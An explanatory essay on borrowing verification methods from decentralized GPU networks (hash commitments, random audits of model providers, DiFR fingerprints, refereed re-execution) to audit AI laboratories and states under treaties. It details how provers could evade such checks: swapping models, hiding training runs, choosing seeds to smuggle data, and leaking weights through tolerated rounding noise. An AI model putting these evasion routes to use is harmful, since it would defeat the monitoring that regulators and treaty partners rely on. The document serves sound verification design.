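# Checking AI laboratories and states with verification methods from decentralized computing networks

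## Two kinds of party under audit: paid strangers, and laboratories or states

A decentralized computing network is a marketplace in which many separate owners of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) rent them to customers they have never met. Software matches each job to a GPU, logs the result and pays the owner, on some networks in a cryptocurrency token. The job may be inference (running a finished model to answer a request) or training (producing or adjusting the model). *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) lists thirteen start-ups working on versions of this idea.

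A decentralized computing network has to check its providers because it pays them. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, Lin and Zhang (2026) propose a network called the Open Inference Market and compare it with volunteer projects such as SETI@home, whose participants lent their home computers to science for free. Those volunteers had little to gain from faking results, though the projects still ran random checks against saboteurs. A paid provider can run a small, cheap model, bill for a large one and keep the difference. Bitcoin avoids this problem because the work it rewards takes enormous computation to do but only a single hash calculation to check. With AI inference, checking an answer takes about as much computation as producing it.

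Since about 2023, researchers who want to check AI laboratories and states have also taken an interest in these methods. Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, make safety claims that outsiders mostly cannot confirm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to verify those claims with deep access to non-public information. An auditor might check whether the company ran the dangerous-capability tests it reports, whether the model it sells is the one it tested, and how well it guards its systems against theft. Rules between states could go further. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives hypothetical examples, such as testing every frontier model for risks to international security, halting work on a model while its risks remain unmanageable, and restricting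 models specialized for military purposes. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

Decentralized computing networks and regulators both need to establish that a computation on somebody else's machine was run as described, and the governance literature already borrows the networks' methods. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a study of power meters as a treaty instrument, leaves it to methods such as re-execution (running the computation again) and zero-knowledge proofs (cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement) to confirm that declared work ran. Whether these methods work for regulators depends a good deal on who is under audit.

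### Provers, verifiers and commitments

In computer science, the prover is the party whose computation is being checked, which here may be a GPU owner, a laboratory or a state. The verifier examines the prover's claims and may be a customer, an auditor, a regulator or a rival state. Under some treaties, each government would be both prover and verifier.

Most schemes begin by making the prover record something that it cannot later alter without detection. The basic tool is a hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find two different files that give the same one. A prover who publishes the hash of a file has made a commitment. The file stays private, but if the prover later changes it, the hash will no longer match.

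Publishing a separate hash for every job soon gets unwieldy, so provers combine many into one. Suppose a GPU owner has answered four requests and kept the records z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄. With h for the hash function, the owner computes

a = h(h(z₁), h(z₂)),  b = h(h(z₃), h(z₄)),  r = h(a, b)

and publishes only r, the Merkle root. A week later the verifier asks to see the third record. The owner hands over z₃ along with two hashes, h(z₄) and a. The verifier hashes z₃, joins the result with h(z₄) to get b, joins a with b, and compares the outcome with the published r. If the owner has changed one character of z₃ in the meantime, the two will not match. The verifier has read one record and learned nothing about the other three. With about a million records the same check takes twenty accompanying hashes instead of two, or 640 bytes at the common length of 32 bytes each.

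The records can be almost anything, including the intermediate results of a calculation, the saved states of a model during training, or the traffic on a data centre's cables. A verifier could guess a short or predictable record and confirm the guess by hashing it, so careful protocols mix in a random value, called a salt, before hashing. In Lin and Zhang's design, the contract between customer and provider contains a salted hash of the request, presumably for this reason, though the paper does not discuss it at length.

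A more serious limit is that a Merkle root fixes only the records the prover chose to include. An auditor can't tell from the root whether the record of job three is true, or whether the prover ran a fifth job and left it out. A customer who bought four jobs has no reason to care about a fifth, but finding it may be the main purpose of a treaty inspection.

### What the cheat wants, and what the cheat can lose

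A threat model is a set of assumptions about who might cheat, why, and with what means. The table sets the usual assumptions about a network's providers beside those that fit a laboratory or a state. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever has them can run it.)

| | GPU owner in a network | Frontier laboratory | State under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anonymous and replaceable; a new account is free | Known; one of a few companies | Known; one of a few countries |
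| Motive | Saving GPU time and electricity, or collecting rewards | Commercial lead, speed, avoiding an awkward finding | Strategic or military lead |
| Budget | One card or a few | Billions of dollars | A treasury and an intelligence service |
| Who holds the model weights | The customer or the public; the owner gets a copy | The laboratory, as a trade secret | The state or its companies, as a national asset |
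| What others can confiscate | Unpaid earnings, perhaps a small deposit | Fines, contracts, certification | Very little directly; others can retaliate or withdraw benefits |
| Who judges disputes | The operator, the customer or a program on a blockchain | Auditors, regulators, courts | Nobody above the parties |
| Harm from one undetected violation | Usually one bad answer | Possibly a dangerous model in use | Possibly the purpose of the treaty |

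The ease of creating new identities has shaped the networks' defences more than anything else on this list. In April 2024 about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect to io.net, a network built on the Solana blockchain, according to its chief executive's account in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The attackers wanted a share of an expected token giveaway, as Protos reported in *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person poses as many. Where anybody can do that, a ban doesn't keep anyone out, so Lin and Zhang assume that an expelled worker immediately returns under a new name. The network can therefore penalize a worker only by withholding money it has not yet paid out.

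Laboratories and states such as China, unlike paid strangers, cannot return under a new name after being caught, so a verifier can impose lasting penalties on them. But the verifier cannot replace a treaty partner, whereas a network that distrusts a provider can drop it and send the job elsewhere. Wrongly expelling a provider costs one honest stranger a few dollars, while falsely accusing a treaty partner does far more damage, a problem that few network designers have had to consider.

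The two kinds of party have different motives, so they cheat in opposite directions. A dishonest provider does less computation than it claims. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proof system for commercial model services, lists realistic cheats that save money this way: sending some requests to a cheaper model, storing numbers at lower precision, and skipping layers of the network. A laboratory or state with something to hide does more computation than it declares. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) addresses cheats of this sort, such as slipping unreported requests into a batch the GPU is already processing, or hiding messages in a model's ordinary output. A check that looks for missing work can fail to detect any of these cheats.

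Some network designers consider malice as well as laziness. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a protocol from the company Gensyn, distinguishes a lazy server, which trains a model for less time than agreed, from a malicious one, which plants a backdoor in it. Still, the economic designs rely heavily on the assumption that cheaters are greedy. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues assume a rational adversary, who maximizes a reward and has no wish to cause damage for its own sake, and they argue that this assumption makes reliable results possible even when most machines are dishonest.

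Workers who only want money also have a limited amount to gain from cheating. Lin and Zhang observe that as long as honest work is profitable, the cost a cheat saves on a job must be smaller than the payment for it. BeeNet, a live network that they describe, pays owners about $0.056 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, a card producing 400 tokens a second around the clock would earn a little under $2 a day. BeeNet holds earnings back for seven days, so a cheat risks losing about $14, which is enough of a deterrent when the gain from one faked job is a fraction of a cent. Lin and Zhang admit that the limit no longer holds if a worker can profit from the job in some other way, for instance by selling the customer's prompts. It also doesn't hold for a secret weapons programme, where the gain from cheating would be far larger.

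A regulator can, however, use more expensive checks than a decentralized network can. At five or six cents per million tokens, a network can afford only very cheap checks. Brundage and colleagues put a basic laboratory audit at $300,000 to $600,000, and continuous verification at several million dollars a year, both "with very high uncertainty". These are small amounts compared with a training programme that costs billions. Some methods that are too expensive for a marketplace could therefore be practical here, if they work against a prover as skilled as a laboratory or state.

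The weights are a harder obstacle. In Verde, the client chooses the network, the starting weights and the training data, so a referee who re-runs part of the job sees nothing that the client did not already have. Nobody outside a frontier laboratory has all of this for the laboratory's models. *FlashProve-Next* covers an intermediate case, in which the commercial provider keeps all the weights and the customer has only the request, the visible answer, a proof and an identifier for the model.

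A network can write its rules into software that enforces them by releasing or withholding payment, but states have no such arrangement. Baker and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear agreements but refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. States then respond politically, with sanctions or export controls, or by breaking the same rule in return.

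### When the inspector is also a thief

Customers rarely threaten the GPU owners they hire and are, if anything, the ones at risk, since the owner of an ordinary machine can read the prompts that pass through it. Between rival states, the verifier may be more dangerous than the prover. Cankaya makes worst-case assumptions about both parties in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules undetected, and the verifier is another such alliance trying to steal the prover's weights, code and training data.

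A verifier would ask about nearly everything a laboratory has that is worth stealing. The declarations that Baker and colleagues have in mind would cover model weights, training and usage data, and training code. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between disclosure and secrecy the transparency-security tradeoff, and regard it as the central political difficulty for some agreements. A government that will be both prover and verifier must accept a system that lets it see enough of its rival while the rival sees just as much of it.

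A sound method can still be useless for a treaty, for example if it requires handing the model to the inspector for a re-run. Cankaya's system overview proposes using commitments to avoid this problem. The prover keeps all its records on its own premises and sends the verifier only signed hashes of them. A random selection of the originals later goes into a sealed computer, which releases only an answer in a format both sides agreed beforehand. Each side must also assume that any chip made by the other may contain a hidden trap, so they can't simply trust the hardware.

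Domestic audits face a milder form of the same problem. A laboratory may fear that its auditor will leak information to competitors it also audits, but both parties answer to the same courts, so the laboratory can sue. Brundage and colleagues suggest arrangements that companies already use in mergers, such as isolated rooms and separate teams under confidentiality agreements. They also report that the organization OpenMined has tested protected evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems outside production.

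### The covert adversary

An idea from cryptography somewhat eases the difficulty of policing a state. Cryptographers had traditionally designed protocols either for semi-honest parties, who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should from the messages, or for malicious parties, who may do anything. Protocols that protect against malicious parties are inefficient. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) described a party in between, the covert adversary, who will break any rule but wants to avoid getting caught. They had in mind business, politics and diplomacy, where exposure brings embarrassment and a lost reputation.

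Under Aumann and Lindell's definition, a protocol has a deterrence factor ε, greater than 0 and at most 1, if any strategy that could cheat successfully with probability p is detected with probability at least ε × p. At ε = 1/2, an adversary with a trick that could always work has at least a 50% chance of being caught. The adversary may still get away with it, so the honest parties are assured only that cheating is risky. In exchange, they get a much more efficient protocol. For ε = 1/2, Aumann and Lindell built one for general two-party computation that is only a constant factor slower than the classic semi-honest version.

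Cankaya's working paper applies this to states and describes it as an inversion of the fortress problem. The defender of a fortress has to succeed every time, because an attacker who does not care about exposure can try again after every failure. A state that wants to remain a respected member of an agreement cannot keep trying, because one visible failure ends the deception. The verifier can therefore combine several imperfect methods of detection. A cheating state must get past all of them at every attempt, while a random check needs to find only one violation. On this view, judging a state by the size of its cyber force overstates the difficulty of deterring it, because most of what such a force can do is of no use to a state that must never leave a trace.

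That reasoning seems sound as far as resources go, but deterrence also depends on how much a party gains by cheating. Cankaya says cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. Lin and Zhang use the same inequality for GPU owners, whose gain on a job cannot exceed its price. Nobody knows how to put a limit on a state's gain. Since a probability never exceeds 1, the condition fails whenever the gain is larger than the loss from exposure, however good the monitoring. A government that expected a decisive military lead from one secret model might accept certain discovery. Monitoring would still usefully warn the other parties, but it would not deter that government. Aumann and Lindell recognized this difficulty in their own setting and warned against assuming that players will avoid exposure whatever they must give up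 to do so.

The working paper itself describes two further weaknesses. The first is that a state can build a replica of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret before making a real attempt. Cankaya replies that the attack must still defeat every layer at once. The second is deniability. A hash may fail to match because of fraud, faulty evaluation software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and a cheat who can plausibly blame the equipment has less to fear. The parties would need to test the system for its typical false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. Cankaya describes the threat model as under-developed and asks security specialists to correct it, so the paper's conclusion about states is better treated as a promising hypothesis than as an established result.

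### Execution, completeness and property claims

"Verifying an AI laboratory" can mean several things, and a method that is excellent for one may be useless for another. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale AI into four subgoals, which involve three kinds of claim.

Subgoal 1.A is to verify the execution claim that the prover carried out the training or inference as declared. Subgoal 1.B takes the declaration as accurate and checks the property claim that the declared models, data and code have the qualities the rules demand. For example, the rules may demand that a model fail a test of its ability to help build a biological weapon. Subgoals 2.A and 2.B together check the completeness claim that the prover computed nothing significant beyond what it declared. The verifier has to establish under 2.A that no large undeclared work took place in the data centres it knows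 about, and under 2.B that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A prover that wants to break the rules will violate whichever subgoal carries the lowest chance of detection, so the regime is roughly as strong as its check on that subgoal, however well it checks the others.

Networks mostly need only execution claims. Lin and Zhang require only that each purchased job be honest in expectation. The buyer loses nothing if the GPU's owner uses it at other times for video games or a rival customer's work. Buyers choose the model themselves, so they don't need the network to certify what it is like. Networks sometimes need more than execution claims. The fake GPUs at io.net show that a network may have to check whether a machine exists. Customers with confidential data also need assurance that the provider has not copied it, which is why designs such as *Decentralized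 Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) rely on protected hardware. Neither exception requires providers to account for everything their chips do.

Regulators do make that demand, and research on it tends to address one part at a time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes to hash and timestamp all traffic in and out of a data centre, addresses subgoals 1.A and 2.A but not 1.B. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* assumes that the declared work ran and examines only whether a power meter could reveal additional work. Actual auditing is less advanced than this research. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and audits at the lower two do not detect undisclosed training runs. An audit at the third level could find major hidden runs if it had adequate compute accounting, which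 reconciles all chip use with declared purposes. In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult to achieve and the fourth, which would withstand a determined and well-funded deceiver, infeasible.

An invented but plausible example shows how far apart these claims are. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 GPUs, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That scale is reasonable, since Baker and colleagues count the use of thousands or more high-end chips over several months as large, and note that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Together the GPUs perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. One GPU alone would need some 790 years, so a network can safely ignore what the owner of a single GPU does with it outside paid jobs.

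Suppose a laboratory declares one such run in a 30-day month and proves that every step of it was correct. The proof covers less than a tenth of what the cluster could compute in that month, and the remaining 27 days leave room for nine more runs of the same size. Even if the laboratory kept 99 per cent of its GPUs on declared work all year, it could complete a secret run of 10²⁵ operations on the other thousand in about 289 days, and a verifier who could account for the cluster's computation only to within 1 per cent might never notice.

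## Random audits of a model provider

A decentralized network lacks the resources to check every job it pays for, so its verifier checks a few at random. A provider that cheats regularly will eventually be checked on a job where it cheated. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to companies that sell access to a secret model over the internet. Such a company can save money by using a smaller model or lower precision, as a GPU owner might, but it can also bill for hidden reasoning tokens that no model generated. The customer sees only the text and the bill. *IMMACULATE* is a good test case for governance because the weights stay secret throughout and because it specifies exactly what kind of cheating it is meant to catch.

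### From the commitment to the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses a random number to draw the next token. The protocol uses the logits as evidence.

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision version of its model. This fixes the model against which the auditor will judge all later answers.
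2. For every query from any user, the provider records the logits behind each choice of token. It returns a salted hash of this record with the answer and the token count. A shortcut lets it store only which tokens ranked highest, so that even the largest open models need about 1 kilobyte per token.
3. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and sends random prompts. Once an answer and its hash have arrived, the auditor reveals itself and demands a proof. By then the provider can no longer change the record.
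4. The provider runs the full-precision model on the same prompt. It proves that the tokens it sent follow from the committed logits, that the reference logits come from the committed model, and that the answer and the token count match. The proof also reveals how far apart the two sets of logits were at each step.
5. The auditor flags the answer if too many steps show a large distance, and rejects the provider after too many flags.

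The auditor measures a distance instead of testing for equality because two honest runs of the same model rarely agree exactly. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, since each sum rounds back down, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. On a GPU, the order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the GPU is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model gave 80 different answers over 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though it always took its top-ranked token.

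A rounding error can tip a close choice between two tokens, after which the original and reference runs produce texts with little in common. Guo and colleagues therefore force the reference run to use the original run's token at every step, and compare only the logits. They call the result the logit distance distribution. Their main measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. If the service gave two candidate tokens 60% and 40%, and the reference run gives them 58% and 42%, the distance is 0.02.

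Let p(t₁) be the share of an answer's steps whose distance exceeds a threshold t₁. The auditor flags the answer if p(t₁) exceeds a second threshold, t₂. To set the thresholds, the provider first runs both its honest model and the low-precision version on a large set of prompts inside protected hardware. The auditor then picks the pair of thresholds with the fewest expected false alarms among those that flag more than 5% of the low-precision answers.

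### How many audits are enough

Suppose the provider cheats on a share α of its queries, and one check catches a cheated answer with probability d. A random audit then exposes the provider with probability αd and misses with probability 1 − αd. If the audits are independent, the provider survives N of them with probability (1 − αd)^N. The auditor decides what chance of escape, η, is acceptable and solves

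(1 − αd)^N = η,  which gives  N = ln η / ln(1 − αd).

Guo and colleagues give an example with α = 10%, d = 1% and η = 5%. Then N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 audits. When η is 5% and αd is small, N is close to 3/(αd).

The total number of queries doesn't appear in the formula, so a provider that answers billions of queries a day needs no more audits than one that answers a million. As the number of queries grows, the share that must be audited shrinks. Even a check that misses 99 out of 100 cheated answers can eventually catch a provider that keeps cheating.

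The example assumes that a single flag proves guilt, which requires a check with no false alarms. In the full protocol, the auditor makes about 3,000 audits a day and tolerates up to three flags. An honest provider then has less than one chance in ten million of being rejected on a given day. But a provider with αd = 0.1% gets three flags a day on average, and the chance of more than three on a given day is only about 35%, compared with 95% in the example. If the cheating continues, the chance of detecting it passes 95% after about a week. That delay hardly matters for overbilling, but it might matter for a violation that is finished within a week.

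### Detection rates and the cost of proof

Guo and colleagues tested the protocol on four open models with 500 questions from each of three public datasets. For Llama 3 70B, about 0.017% of steps in honest 16-bit runs had a distance above 0.1. The share was 1.7% when they ran the model in 8-bit arithmetic and 11% when they replaced it with the much smaller Llama 3 8B. When applied to one answer at a time, the check caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a substituted model, depending on the model and the dataset. It caught only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers produced in 8-bit arithmetic, which is enough according to the formula. They did not test overbilling separately, and argue that padding the token count is equivalent to running a different model with dummy steps.

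The false-alarm rate is less certain. The team estimates that it is below one in 100,000, but none of their few thousand honest runs triggered an alarm, and that is too few runs to measure a rate so low. They instead extrapolated from the most extreme distances in those runs using extreme value theory, which estimates the odds of events rarer than any yet observed. Changing how they set the thresholds raised the estimate for one model to as much as 6 in 100,000, while a stricter setting cut its detection rate to 0.44%. A customer choosing between providers can accept this uncertainty, but a treaty inspector would want far more honest runs before accusing anyone.

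The claim of about 1% overhead covers only storing and hashing the records, which slowed the service by 0.3% to 1.0%. It does not include the proofs. In place of a zero-knowledge proof, the prototype re-runs the model in 32-bit arithmetic inside a protected area of an Intel processor, which takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer took on GPUs. The prototype therefore still relies on trusted hardware, although the provider does not have to buy special GPUs.

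The proofs add little work to a service with enough traffic. At the slower rate, 3,000 audits take as long as 2.7 million ordinary answers, or about 0.3% of the work of a service with a billion queries a day. A service with a million queries a day would spend more time on the audits than on answering its customers. The 1% figure therefore applies to a large public service, but not to a model that a laboratory runs internally for a few hundred researchers.

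### Telling rounding noise from a wrong model

Auditors have to measure how much disagreement to allow, because nobody can work it out from first principles. Karvonen and colleagues propose two scores for this. They first run the model honestly on trusted machines, in every configuration they are prepared to accept, and score the outputs. They then flag only outputs that deviate more than the honest ones did.

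Token-DiFR needs nothing from the provider except the text and a shared random seed. Most serving software picks a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can regenerate the same noise, and an honest provider then has almost no freedom left. If the auditor's run picks token t̂ and the provider returned token t*, the score is

δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*]),

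where ℓ stands for the auditor's logits, g for the noise and T for the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. When the tokens match, as they do over 98% of the time in honest runs, δ is zero. It is slightly above zero if rounding has tipped a near tie, and large if the auditor's model would hardly have considered the provider's token. The auditor caps extreme values and averages the score over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Reading a finished text is also quicker than writing one, since the model can process all the tokens in parallel, often at three to five times the speed.

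Activation-DiFR compares the model's internal values, or activations, of which there are several thousand per token. The provider compresses them into a handful of numbers, using a random projection that both sides know, and sends these numbers as a fingerprint. This makes every token useful as evidence, even when the two texts agree. However, a provider could take text from anywhere, run the declared model over it, and produce perfect fingerprints. A match therefore shows that the declared model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote the text.

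Karvonen and colleagues report their results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch of tokens scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, Token-DiFR reached 0.999 in detecting 4-bit weights after 300 tokens, and Activation-DiFR did so after two tokens. Storing the model's working memory in 8 bits is a subtler change, and Token-DiFR needed about 3,000 tokens to detect it, while Activation-DiFR needed eight to sixteen. Unless the auditor used the same type of GPU and software as the provider, Token-DiFR largely failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, with an AUC of 0.77 after 10,000 tokens.

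IMMACULATE's 1.3% and these figures come from different tests, so they do not show that its statistic is weaker. IMMACULATE tests single answers and allows about one false alarm in 100,000, whereas the DiFR experiments test batches of tokens and often allow one in 100. In practice, the methods differ in whether the auditor needs the weights. To compute either DiFR score, the auditor must run the model, which is easy with an open model but impossible for an outsider when the model is secret. IMMACULATE instead has the provider do the comparison and prove the result.

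The width of the noise band is partly a choice. One honest setup, which ran the same model in a different software library, deviated about as much as the 8-bit cheat did. DiFR treats that deviation as too large to accept and leaves the setup out of its main honest baseline. Two states would have to negotiate such decisions, and each would know which cheats a wider band lets through.

A result outside the band does not prove fraud either. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B, using about half a million tokens from each. Groq and SiliconFlow scored close to what they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more, but the team found that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the gap. In an arms-control dispute, establishing an innocent cause like this could take months.

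A prover can hide data in any discrepancy the auditor tolerates. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that even with a shared seed, the tolerance for rounding noise leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then smuggle out 40 megabits a second, enough for a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is serving text and that the attacker controls all of it. The obvious remedy is to remove the noise. Exact repetition is already possible on identical hardware with the same software and batch of requests, so a treaty could require the prover to log those details.

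### A cheat that does not need to save money

Guo and colleagues assume a provider that cheats on at least 10% of queries, never spends extra to cheat, and cannot tell an audit from ordinary traffic. This is reasonable for a company trying to cut costs, because cheating on one query in a thousand would save very little.

A laboratory or a state has no reason to cheat in bulk. A government that wants its model to help one military customer with a forbidden task may need only a few dozen answers. Even unlimited audits could miss those, because the auditor sends its own prompts. If the model behaves differently only for certain accounts or questions, the auditor will see no cheated answers.

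The protocol is even weaker against cheating that uses extra computation. The team shows that a provider gains nothing by committing to fabricated logits, but this argument requires the provider to use the best imitation of the declared model that its computing budget allows. A laboratory with enough computing power for two models can run the declared one perfectly for every customer, pass every audit, and train the other separately.

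A provider willing to spend more could also use a subtler attack to hide information in its answers, though the rule against costly attacks puts this out of scope. In the published pseudo-code, the server picks the random seed for each answer, so it could generate a thousand answers to the same prompt with different seeds and send the one it prefers. The proof would still pass because the committed model did produce that answer, and choosing among a thousand answers would let the server hide about ten bits in each reply. DiFR recommends letting customers set the seed, which would prevent this.

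Auditors also have difficulty staying unrecognised. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studies relays, intermediaries that pass requests on to another company's model. It concludes that special test prompts are good at exposing a disguised substitute but that the relay can recognise them. Karvonen and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in the simplest use of their own method. An auditor without the seed can still check answers at temperature zero, where the model always takes its top-ranked token, but a provider could then behave well at temperature zero and cheat at every other setting. IMMACULATE's auditor reveals itself after each query, so it would need a steady supply of fresh accounts. A model inside a defence ministry has no public customers for an auditor to imitate.

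### Commit first, then draw

The auditor does not need a disguise if the prover must commit to records of all its work before anybody chooses what to check. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) applies this order within a single run of a model. The prover commits to the values at every boundary between chunks of the computation, and only then does the verifier draw the chunks that the prover must prove. Llama 2 70B has 163 chunks. The verifier always checks the first and last and draws three of the other 161, so it catches a single false chunk among those 161 with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. A stronger proof would not help, because the false chunk is usually not drawn. A 95% chance of catching the prover would require 160 audits, and the prover would have to repeat the same falsification every time.

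The prover must also be unable to predict the draw. Many cryptographic protocols avoid a live exchange of messages by computing the random choice from the commitment itself. Lim and Yong point out that a dishonest prover can then falsify a chunk, privately compute which chunks the draw would select, and keep changing the falsified values until the draw misses them. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small older model. At that speed, a prover could evade a sample with a 99% chance of detecting the falsified chunk after about a hundred attempts, which would take little more than a second.

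They propose that the prover register exactly one commitment per job, after which the verifier supplies a fresh random number or both sides use a public source of randomness. Rival states might not accept a number from each other or from a third party. They could then use the coin flip that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes for cleaning up network traffic, in which each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the two are combined to produce the result. The prover can still refuse to answer after seeing an unfavorable draw, so the rules must set in advance how many lost records and broken disks the verifier will excuse.

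### A hidden training run and a forbidden query

With committed records, the formula for N applies to much more than the answers of a public service. Take again the invented cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which has 876 million GPU-hours in a year. A secret training run of 10²⁵ operations occupies the whole cluster for 2.9 days and uses 6.9 million GPU-hours. Suppose the verifier picks a GPU and an hour at random, asks what the GPU was doing, and can always tell a true answer from a false one. Then α = 0.79%, d = 1, and about 380 checks give a 95% chance of hitting the secret run. Spreading the run over the whole year would not help the laboratory, because the run would still use the same number of GPU-hours.

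Suppose the treaty forbids queries such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and the laboratory answers one of these for every million permitted queries. With a check that catches every violation, the verifier needs about 3 million samples. The table also covers a check that catches only one violation in a hundred.

| Violation | Share α | Catch rate d | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
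| Another model answers every query | 100% | 1% | about 300 |
| Another model answers a tenth of queries | 10% | 1% | about 3,000 |
| One hidden run of 10²⁵ operations | 0.79% | 100% | about 380 |
| The same run, with a weak check | 0.79% | 1% | about 38,000 |
| One forbidden query in a million | 0.0001% | 100% | about 3 million |
| The same query, with a weak check | 0.0001% | 1% | about 300 million |

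On a service with a billion queries a day, three million samples are 0.3% of one day's traffic, and software that screens text could read them. Proving each one at the prototype's speed, however, would take longer than answering the whole day's queries. The logit distances would not reveal a forbidden query either, since the declared model may have answered it faithfully. The verifier has to judge what the text says, and nobody has a perfect test for that. By the time one forbidden query turns up in the sample, the service has probably answered hundreds more. If there was only one, the chance of finding it is the share of all records that the verifier reads.

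Random checks are therefore good for catching violations that recur constantly or use a noticeable share of something countable. Their most promising use in a safety audit is probably to confirm that a laboratory is still serving the model that passed its tests. The auditor would take the hash at the time of testing. If the laboratory then switched every customer to another model, a few hundred audits should expose the switch, even with a weak check. The catch rate is less clear if the new model is a lightly retrained version of the old one. Guo and colleagues tested the substitutions that save money (smaller models and lower precision), but a retrained model of the same size saves none.

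### Sampling from an incomplete list

The figure of 380 checks assumes that the verifier samples from all the GPU-hours in the cluster. If it samples from the laboratory's own list of jobs and the secret run is not on that list, α is zero and no number of checks will find it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a similar calculation, in which 3,200 random challenges detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence. Those challenges sample the hashed cable traffic, which is on record whether or not the laboratory declares it.

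Commercial billing has the same problem on a small scale. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a broker that buys model calls for a customer. The customer authorizes two calls, but the broker submits the receipt for one twice and omits the other. Both receipts on the bill are genuine and the total is correct, so an auditor who checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong. The paper proposes a protocol in which the broker and the model provider both sign a record of each call that passes between them. Anyone who keeps a copy can send it directly to the auditor, who then requires exactly one receipt for every recorded call.

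This works because a second company took part in the missing call and may have kept its copy. When a laboratory trains a secret model on its own chips, it is both customer and supplier, so no outsider holds a receipt. The verifier then needs another source for the complete list, such as a count of the chips or a tap on the cables, before sampling from the list is useful.

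## Settling disputes by re-running a single step

Random checks catch a provider that cheats often, but a provider can spoil a training run by cheating once. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. If a provider falsifies only one step in a million, a check of one random step will miss the fraud 999,999 times out of a million.

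Refereed delegation deals with this by giving the whole job to at least two providers and comparing their answers. If the answers differ, a referee with very little computing power works out which provider was wrong. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published a version for ordinary computer programs in 2013, and Gensyn adapted it to AI in its Verde protocol in February 2025. Arun and colleagues show that with a referee, the client gets the right answer if even one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote would protect the client only if most providers were honest.

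### Finding the first disagreement

Two providers who start with the same weights and finish with different ones must have diverged at some step. Suppose the job has a million steps. The referee asks both providers for a hash of their weights after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the providers diverged later, and if not, they had already diverged. Each comparison halves the range of steps to search, so after 20 comparisons only one step remains (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million). That step might consist of 10,000 operations, such as multiplying two matrices. The referee can isolate one of them with 14 more comparisons, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, and then perform that operation itself to see which provider got it right. By then it has received 34 hashes from each provider, or about two kilobytes in all.

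Providers can't keep a copy of a large model after every step. Even hashing the full training state of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip. Verde therefore has each provider save up to about 100 checkpoints during training and send all their hashes at once. In the example, the checkpoints would be 10,000 steps apart, so the first comparison narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps. Both providers re-run those steps and save a checkpoint every 100. The second comparison narrows the dispute to 100 steps, which they re-run, saving a checkpoint after each one. The third comparison identifies the disputed step. Each provider repeats only about 1% of the job. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 100 checkpoints take up a few terabytes. Saving 20 would need only a few hundred gigabytes, but the providers would then repeat about 5% of the job.

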